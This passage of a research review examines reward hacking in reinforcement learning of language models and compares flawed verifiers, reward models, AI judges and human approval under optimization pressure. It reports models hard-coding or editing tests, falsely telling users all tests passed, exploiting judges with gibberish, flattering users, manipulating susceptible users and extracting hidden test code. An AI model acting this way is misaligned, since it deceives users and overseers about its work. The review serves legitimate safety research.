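Difficulty had a stronger effect. Of about 500 lists from all the models tested, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks, as one would expect if models start hacking when they cannot find an honest solution. Roughly three-quarters of the lists came from one small model, GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 mini produced more lists at higher reasoning settings, with none at low, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

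Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no growth in hacking. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same problems. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests for reward, and five used the extra ones. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

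In training with the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. These weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the models trained with them did only 0.2 points worse than the others on new problems. Zhang put the upper bound on that loss at 0.75 points.

An audit of all 2,821 false positives found that 48% were incorrect programs, while the rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests. The models were already making the same mistakes before training. The untrained model's false-positive rate on each problem predicted where rewarded false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

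Zhang then doubled the length of training to 800 steps, using two other small models and three runs for each set of tests, and again found no growth in hacking. For one model the experiment could have detected a fairly small rise, but for the other it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. Zhang's models had no more than 1.5 billion parameters and the programs were short, so the result may not carry over to large reasoning models. Still, the result shows that doubling the pressure on a leaky verifier need not increase hacking.

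Zhang cites Stroebl and colleagues (2024), who found that false positives limit the accuracy a developer can get by resampling from a fixed model until a program passes. If 15% of the passing answers to a problem are wrong, the first one to pass has a 15% chance of being wrong, however many samples the developer is willing to draw.

### Verifiers with planted flaws

The exact solutions let the probabilities for each prompt change separately, whereas real training takes small steps on a network that all prompts share. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when these steps increase hacking. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct one. It falls when

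$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from more of the accepted responses being hacks, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward rises by a fifth, but the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues identified two influences on q. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a common hack tends to reinforce itself. Second, because all responses come from the same network, a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones may favor hacks even more, but it can also suppress them.

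In simulations of a simplified choice problem, the effect of training depended on how common hacks were at the start, which was the only thing varied. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues also tested Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying it was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

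A short run can produce almost complete hacking if the exploit is already common. The experiment doesn't show how a policy would discover a rare exploit, because Moya and colleagues put this one in both the prompts and the fine-tuning data. Adding a correction based on accurate labels for a quarter of the accepted responses raised correctness to 95.2%. Such labels have to come from outside the verifier, because it gives correct responses and hacks the same reward.

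*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how many prompts a flaw affects. The policy was a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run. Li and colleagues planted these wrong answers in a small part of the earlier supervised training, so that they made up about 12.8% of rewarded answers when reinforcement learning began.

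After 400 steps, hacks had fallen to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but were at 16.0% when all problems shared one. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, half of them below the starting level. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where hacks fell by about 10 percentage points when the wrong answers differed and rose by 66 when they were the same.

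The contrast arises because the problems share one network. Suppose the verifier accepts the answer "00" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Whenever the policy outputs "00" on one of those 63, the update makes that answer less likely there and, through the shared weights, on the first problem too. If the verifier accepts "00" everywhere, there are no rejections to make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

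They also raised the pressure by increasing the learning rate, which moves the policy further in a given number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, use of the shared hack rose by an average of 3 percentage points. At 0.003 it rose by 60, while hacks that worked on a single problem still fell by about 10. At even higher learning rates, the single-problem hacks also became more common, and accuracy collapsed. More pressure therefore increased both kinds of hacking, but the single-problem hacks needed much more of it.

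When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong KL penalty unexpectedly reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it kept hacks at their starting level when training would otherwise have removed them.

Li and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why earlier studies disagree. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one MBPP problem is usually useless on the next. Editing a test file, however, can work on every task, and listing the eastbound trains and exiting a program early are similarly general. The suggestion fits the results so far, but Li and colleagues have not tested it on full-sized language models, and their policy's answers were only two digits long.

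### Gradual decline or sudden adoption

Quality declined gradually in Gao and colleagues' experiment, while hacking in Helff and colleagues' run rose sharply halfway through. The difference could come from using a program that returns pass or fail, or from how rare the exploit is at the start.

Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.05. An exploit that begins in one in a million responses is still below 1% after 188 steps, but it rises from 10% at about step 238 to 90% at about step 328, even though the pressure is constant. A habit such as padding might begin in 20% of responses. At the same growth rate, it would pass 50% by step 29, and its effect on quality would be visible almost from the beginning. Reward models often overrate common habits of this kind, and many small ones growing at different rates would produce a smooth average.

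The experiments with verifiers give only limited support to the idea of sudden adoption:

| Study | Origin of the flaw | Training | Change in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Ordinary method of checking, not planted | About 500 steps, one run | Reward gap grew from about 0 to 3.5 out of 10, mostly after step 250 |
| Zhang | Existing tests, not planted | 400 steps, five runs | 14.5% to 15.2% of rewarded responses |
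| Moya and colleagues | Planted in prompts and fine-tuning data | 20 rounds, five runs | About 50% to 98% of accepted responses |
| Li and colleagues, separate wrong answers | Planted in supervised training | 400 steps, ten runs | 12.8% to 2.5% of rewarded responses |
| Li and colleagues, one shared wrong answer | Planted in supervised training | 400 steps, ten runs | 12.8% to 16.0% of rewarded responses |

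Only the run by Helff and colleagues shows a sudden rise in an exploit that the researchers had not planted. In the two studies with planted flaws, the exploit was already common before reinforcement learning began. Those studies can therefore show what makes hacking grow, but not how it first appears. None of the reward-model experiments used a policy as capable as current reasoning models, so they don't rule out a sudden change under a reward model.

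Because of the curve's shape, developers who rely on spot checks can miss an exploit while it is still rare. In the illustrative case that starts at one in a million, the exploit appears in about 0.15% of responses at step 150. A reviewer who read 200 responses from that step would have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. At step 250, a sample of the same size would contain about 33 cases.

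## Comparisons of different graders under similar pressure

Training against a fixed grader shows what more optimization pressure does, but not whether another grader would have been more reliable under the same pressure. Testing this requires changing the grader and keeping the rest of the run the same. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly matching their runs by the number of training steps, which is only a rough measure of pressure.

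### DeepSeek's two graders

DeepSeek used both kinds of grader. During hacking against the helpfulness reward model, the reward score rose from about 3 to nearly 5 over about 700 steps, while the pass rate on Codeforces problems fell from about 0.35 to 0.28, as read from a chart published by Guo and colleagues. R1-Zero, which trained only on rule-based rewards, kept improving at mathematics over thousands of steps, and 700 steps would have been 7% of its run.

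The reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an extra output for the score, so it had over 200 times as many parameters as the largest reward model that Gao and colleagues tested. But it was trained on somewhat fewer comparisons than theirs, and its size did not prevent overoptimization.

Guo and colleagues report that R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over its last training stage, in which DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 steps. This short period of preference training did no visible harm to the skill that had declined in the other run, although the verifier rewards in the same stage may have offset some harm.

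These results are suggestive, but the runs differed in much more than the grader. R1-Zero started from a pretrained network with a lot left to learn. Its benchmark, AIME, also matched its grader far better than Codeforces matched a reward model for general helpfulness.

A fairer comparison would also include the effect of verifier training on general answers. R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which used verifiers and a reward for keeping to one language, raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score also rose, from 50.1 to 55.8, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2, a small drop that few people would call reward hacking.

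The language reward equals the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. When Guo and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's coding score dropped slightly. A policy can therefore get worse at coding because training rewards something else, without any hacking. R1-Zero's rising accuracy on AIME also does not prove that it never hacked. AIME answers are whole numbers and hard to fake, so the score would not show whether the policy was also special-casing the tests on its coding problems.

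### Swapping only the grader

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with the stored one. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge read the problem, the correct answer and the response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The prompts and the extra rewards for formatting were the same in both. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved after training.

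| Training method | Rule, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy almost doubled its accuracy when trained against the rule but lost nearly all of it when trained against the judge. In the smaller policy's run with the judge, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score climbed steeply. The policy had learned to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores even though the judge was given the correct answer. The smaller policy's results are averaged over three runs per grader, so the 31-point gap between graders is unlikely to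 be due to chance.

The rule did not cause a collapse like this, but formatting could earn up to 3 points and a correct answer only 2. Without regularization, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting, and its accuracy suffered somewhat. Ackermann and colleagues also trained the larger policy for 1,000 steps on MATH, a harder set of problems. In categories where it initially solved less than 20% of the problems, its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then slipped to 14.3%. In the easiest categories, it kept improving slightly.

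They describe this as hacking a rule-based reward by concentrating on easy questions. Poor division of effort is a more accurate description, because the rule still measured correctness accurately and the policy got no credit for wrong answers. The losses after step 250 were also only 1 to 2 points, compared with the 36 points that the same policy lost on GSM8K under the AI judge.

The reward-model experiments used a different task, answering general instructions, with preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy beat a reference response 20.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 21.7% after it without regularization, even though each run was stopped early. With a KL penalty, the win rate after training was 27.6%. Because early stopping avoids the worst of any decline, these results don't show when true quality would have collapsed. They also can't be compared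 directly with the math runs because the tasks differ.

*Gradient regularization*, the remedy they propose, rests on the idea that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. An answer with just the right arrangement of brackets might fool a judge while a slightly different one fails, whereas a good answer should keep its score through small changes of wording. They therefore replace the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness:

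$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\pi) \rVert^2$$

Here J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient, which is large when small changes to the network's weights would change the reward a lot. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to correct the update. In the unregularized run against the judge, the gradient grew as hacking began.

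For the larger policy, the rule's lead over the judge was 71 points without regularization, 17 with a KL penalty and 8 with gradient regularization. How badly a weak grader fails therefore depends heavily on how training applies optimization pressure, which the number of steps doesn't measure. The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that similar responses deserve similar true rewards. This is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could lead a policy into a broad region where the grader is consistently wrong.

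R1-Zero's moving reference model in theory has the same effect as a weaker penalty with a fixed reference. When Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarization, they reached a similar proxy reward, but the policy trained with a moving reference scored clearly higher on a stronger reward model used to measure true quality. They think this is because each time the reference is replaced, training continues from a region where the reward model is more accurate. A moving reference may therefore be less risky than the formula implies.

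### AI verifiers that did and did not fail

A judge no larger than the policy is easy to exploit, so the GSM8K result could reflect the weakness of that particular judge more than a problem with that type of grader. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried several AI verifiers on one policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning competition mathematics with GRPO. They began with a rule-based verifier. Over 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but rule-based verifiers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because a model had written the answer in an unexpected form, such as 90° for 0.5π. They therefore added a small language model to recheck every answer the rule-based verifier rejected.

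When an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers that the rule rejected, the policy averaged 57.3% on math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone, and the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that model to make it a better verifier. On labeled answers that the rule had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations against the fine-tuned verifier, the reward suddenly rose far above GPT-4o's assessment, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to earn reward by answering with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

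Another AI verifier, xVerify, had 3 billion parameters and gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers are easier to mislead when they write out their reasoning. Under the same training recipe, one AI verifier failed badly while two others did not.

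Accuracy on labeled answers did not predict which verifiers would fail, and the results of deliberate attacks predicted it only partly. Meaningless symbols fooled the fine-tuned verifier in 29.5% of attempts and the original in 23.6%. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned verifier in only 10.6% of attempts and the original in 20.8%, yet the policy used gibberish to exploit the fine-tuned one. xVerify resisted almost every attack. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original verifier.

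Chance may also have played a part. A symbol that is rewarded 23.6% of the time yields more reward on average than a real attempt at any problem the policy solves less often than that. The original verifier therefore had an exploitable flaw, and the policy might have found it in a longer run or a repeated one.

### Short runs on human approval

Human graders would not mark a lone bracket correct, but they have other weaknesses. Two experiments from 2024 showed that a policy can exploit these weaknesses without a training run comparable to R1-Zero's.

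Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with a standard RLHF procedure on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often without being correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models were not instructed to mislead, but training rewarded answers that seemed right, and making a wrong answer seem right was apparently easier than finding the right one.

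Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. A spot check of average conversations would probably miss this. Because other language models played the users, the experiment shows what behavior such feedback would reward, but not how many real people would give it.

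In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that hacking requires training runs as long as those of reasoning models. Language models can already write confident explanations for wrong answers, so a model trained for human approval has little new to learn before it can exploit its graders.

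### Grader type and grader quality

A grader's *type* is what produces the reward, such as a person, a reward model, an AI judge or a program. Its *quality* is how closely that reward matches what the developer wants, especially on responses that the policy could learn to write. An exact rule and a poor judge differ in both type and quality, so comparing them doesn't show which property matters. Researchers can test the effect of quality by comparing better and worse graders of the same type.

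Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared two AI judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each response against a rubric. Within each field, the runs used the same settings except for the judge. The judge was either GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76 to 83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92%.

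Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel models marked as unmet. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. The type of grader and the length of the run were held fixed, so the judge's quality determined whether hacking grew.

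Training also widened the difference between the judges. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one and nearly four times as many science criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. Yet the judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake, at 33%, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much as the original policy did.

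The panel could share some of the judges' errors, but HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with their own rubrics, gave a similar result. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the last step, so a developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

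A strong AI verifier may grade better than a rule-based program when answers are hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B reached 95% agreement on 168 difficult answer-checking cases, and that using a strong AI verifier instead of a rule mattered most for training data whose answers were hard to verify.

Even a strong judge is limited by the rubric it applies. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare responses from a policy before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but the original model when they didn't. The trained policy covered more of the required points but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded a response for including something, and few penalized false or unnecessary additions. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this flaw in the rubric as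 a separate problem from a judge's errors, since a perfect judge using the same criteria would have rewarded the same behavior.

The evidence that a reward model's quality matters comes mainly from Gao and colleagues, whose larger reward models withstood more optimization. Results from Ackermann and colleagues are consistent with this. They repeated their whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which produced reward models of differing accuracy. With a KL penalty, the final win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, though the starting policies also differed, so the reward models explain only part of that range. Gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak. Among AI judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with gradient regularization produced about the same result as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it.

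Results for unit tests and other programs used as graders are mixed. A stricter verifier almost eliminated hacking in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, but Zhang gained very little from adding tests. The results probably differ because only the train puzzles had a trick that worked across many problems.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, varied both the type and the quality of the grader in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. Each task uses ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request, to describe a request to use a software tool. A small access-control program allows or blocks the request, and the policy has to explain which features led to the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could determine exactly which features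 mattered to each decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers and also recorded the true reward, which was 0.731 before reinforcement learning.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Its own score after training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the relevant features and no others | – | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
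| Recall only | Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Stating the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers are programs, but the policy hacked them by padding its responses, a behavior better known in models trained with reward models. In a typical case, it cited eight features when only three mattered. Citing everything is the safest way to include what is needed, and neither verifier penalized extra features. With the decision-only verifier, which resembles the usual check on a final answer, the policy almost always stated the correct decision. Every response in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

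An AI judge, on the other hand, did no measurable harm. Its task was easier than most AI judges', because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program computed the rest of the reward. Still, policies hacked programs but not an AI judge in the same number of steps, the opposite of what Ackermann and colleagues saw on GSM8K.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency verifier did so 21% of the time, and a verifier with heavy random noise did so 31% of the time, but the noise slowed learning and did not lead to hacking. Verifiers were exploitable because they gave too much credit to something the policy could easily do more of. They also cite Egashira and colleagues (2026), who put systematic errors into an arithmetic verifier and found that its overall error rate did not predict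 whether training would slow down or collapse.

In ten further runs with other models and software, the sufficiency verifier always produced a worse policy than the exact verifier, and in seven of them the gap was more than twice the standard error. These runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the gap varied widely and all the policies were small and did one narrow task.

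Verifiers have a mixed record partly because some tend to reject correct answers while others tend to accept wrong ones. Rules that check math answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which wastes good attempts but gives a policy nothing to exploit. Test suites for code often err by accepting wrong programs. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan (2026), who found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch. A policy trained on similar tasks could earn full reward for such patches, whereas a wrong number in a math problem would almost always earn nothing.

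## What released models show, and what else changed with the pressure

Released models are far larger than the policies in most of these experiments, and their developers train them against many graders at once. Outsiders can't rerun a commercial model's training with a different verifier, but they can compare its reported behavior with what each explanation predicts. Neither optimization pressure nor the type of grader explains that behavior on its own. If only pressure mattered, chat models with short preference runs should show little hacking, and each generation with a longer run should show more. If only the type of grader mattered, reasoning models should hack at similar rates for as long as developers keep using unit tests.

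### Chat models trained on preferences

Early RLHF systems drifted towards longer answers, which explains much of their apparent progress. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found in three settings that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

*Sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, also appeared after modest training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants of the time. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which increased only some forms of the behavior, so the habit came partly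 from earlier training.

The best-documented failure in a released chat model came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

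OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. The company's reinforcement learning combines rewards from several sources, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

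A small example shows how adding a reward can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the primary grader deducts 0.2 points for flattery, while the users' ratings add 1 point for it. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary grader a weight of 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

$$-0.2(1-w) + w = 1.2w - 0.2$$

This is negative when w is below one sixth and positive when w is above it. The same additional training therefore reduces flattery at a weight of 10% and increases it at 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the mixture of graders can determine whether flattery rises or falls, while the amount of training determines by how much.

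OpenAI reported changes to the rewards and the data but did not mention a longer run or a weaker KL penalty. Its account therefore favors the grader explanation, although OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on user approval. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so a habit that earned more approval in training could also improve the test result. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Choosing which version to release partly by user approval adds selection pressure that the length of the training run does not measure.

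### Reasoning models that game tests

In the system card published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code just to pass the tests instead of solving the task. Usually it returned the expected values directly, like the Fibonacci lookup table, but it also edited tests to match its output. It typically did this after several attempts to solve the task had failed. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

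This fits the prediction that verifier hacking starts on problems a policy cannot solve. It also fits both explanations of hacking, since the shortcut earned reward because of a flawed test and became more common through training. Anthropic did not report how the behavior changed over the training run.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported more precise rates for another reasoning model, o3. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes (2025) found reward hacking in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in 30.4% of 128 attempts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They suggested that the rates might differ because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

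OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason, but the same model attempted both sets of tasks. A difference in training pressure therefore cannot explain the 43-fold gap in how often it exploited scoring code. Training may have given o3 a tendency to do this, but how often it did so depended heavily on the task.

In June 2026, cheating made it difficult for METR (2026) to estimate the *time horizon* of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored attempts that exploited bugs or used prohibited methods.

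| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

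GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had run in the same agent software. This is consistent with more reinforcement learning leading to more hacking, but the evaluation does not report how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, and METR cautions that the software's prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the published text, although METR says that it did not change its conclusions in response.

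Open models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test them before and after reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, the model had to summarize an article whose file was empty, and the scoring code checked only the summary's format. In another, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two settings used programming problems with one incorrect test, so a program had to give a wrong answer to pass every test.

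The tests compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and three similar pairs of models from Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the settings more often. The relative increase in exploit rate was 56% for DeepSeek and ranged from 32% to 170% across the four pairs. It was smallest for OLMo, whose earlier version had already learned from the reasoning of R1 and QwQ-32B.

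Averaged across models, the hacking rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings. All four developers had trained on math and code with verifiers, so hacking increased most in a domain the models had been trained on, but it also rose on tasks unlike those in training. Relative increases can exaggerate the difference. A rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase and a rise from 35% to 50% is a 43% increase, but both add 15 percentage points.

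These pairs are good evidence that something in reasoning training increases hacking. They don't separate the effect of pressure from that of the grader type, because each developer added both a verifier and more optimization between the two versions. Some developers also used reward models, and OLMo's later version had gone through DPO. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits during training or acquired a style of reasoning that made exploits easier to find.

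Among the leading commercial models tested, Grok 4 exploited the settings most often. xAI had described reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, so this result also fits the pressure explanation. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates, even though Anthropic had reported conspicuous test-gaming by Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. A model can rank among the least prone to hacking in one evaluation and do badly in another, so a model's hacking rate means little without knowing the tasks.

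### Fewer hacks in Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 4 system card compares the three models on coding problems that had previously led to reward hacking, on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and in two of Anthropic's training environments.

| Evaluation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
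|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone problems, flagged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hack-prone problems, measured with hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary prompt | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, prompt against hacking | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% |

In its summary of these results, Anthropic said hacking fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 figure appears to predate a correction, since the average of the rates in the table falls by 61%.

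Part of the fall on the hack-prone problems may be an artifact of selection, because Anthropic chose problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already shown some tendency to hack. If a teacher picks the exam questions that one class answered worst, the next class will probably do better on them even if it is no better overall. The rates also fell in other rows, which don't have this selection.

The impossible tasks also show a change in how the models respond to instructions. One task asked for a function that integrates mathematical expressions, but one of its four tests expected 0.1526 when the correct answer was about 0.8427. With an ordinary prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hard-coded the answers to all four tests and told the user that everything passed. Opus 4 added a special case for the faulty test but told the user about it. When the prompt asked for a general solution and a report of any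 incorrect tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still added a special case, whereas Opus 4 reported the error and left the correct function unchanged.

Anthropic lists changes that include better monitoring for hacks during training, people trained to identify them quickly, and environments with fewer vulnerabilities. It also made the reward harder to game and the instructions more consistent with what the reward measured.

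The last change matters because a policy learns from how the reward relates to the instruction. If a prompt asks for a general solution but the tests reward hard-coded answers, training reinforces ignoring the prompt, and this habit could carry over to a user who makes the same request. If the prompt asks only for code that passes the tests, hard-coded answers earn the same reward while following the instruction. So changing the instructions might reduce hacking in use even if the policy took just as many shortcuts in training.

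Anthropic does not mention the amount of reinforcement learning in its account of these changes. If Claude 4 had more of it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the industry's trend at the time suggests, then hacking fell even though pressure rose. That would show that more pressure does not always mean more hacking in released models. It would not show that pressure is harmless, because the repairs to the environments may have removed exploits faster than the model could find them through extra training.

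A single run can produce very different hacking rates in different environments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 54% of the time in one training environment and 4% in the other. The two environments may have contributed different numbers of responses, but this gap is larger than most of the differences between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors. This suggests that developers can reduce hacking a lot by fixing the worst environments, without shortening the run.

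### Capability, tools and longer tasks

Models also became more capable between the RLHF of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2025, and some hacks require skill. Before they were trained with reinforcement learning, some of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested could not make enough progress on the data-entry task to cheat on it, so their low hacking rates reflected a lack of ability as much as a lack of inclination. The hard programming problems probably had a similar effect, since a model counted as hacking only if it passed all the valid tests as well as the faulty one.

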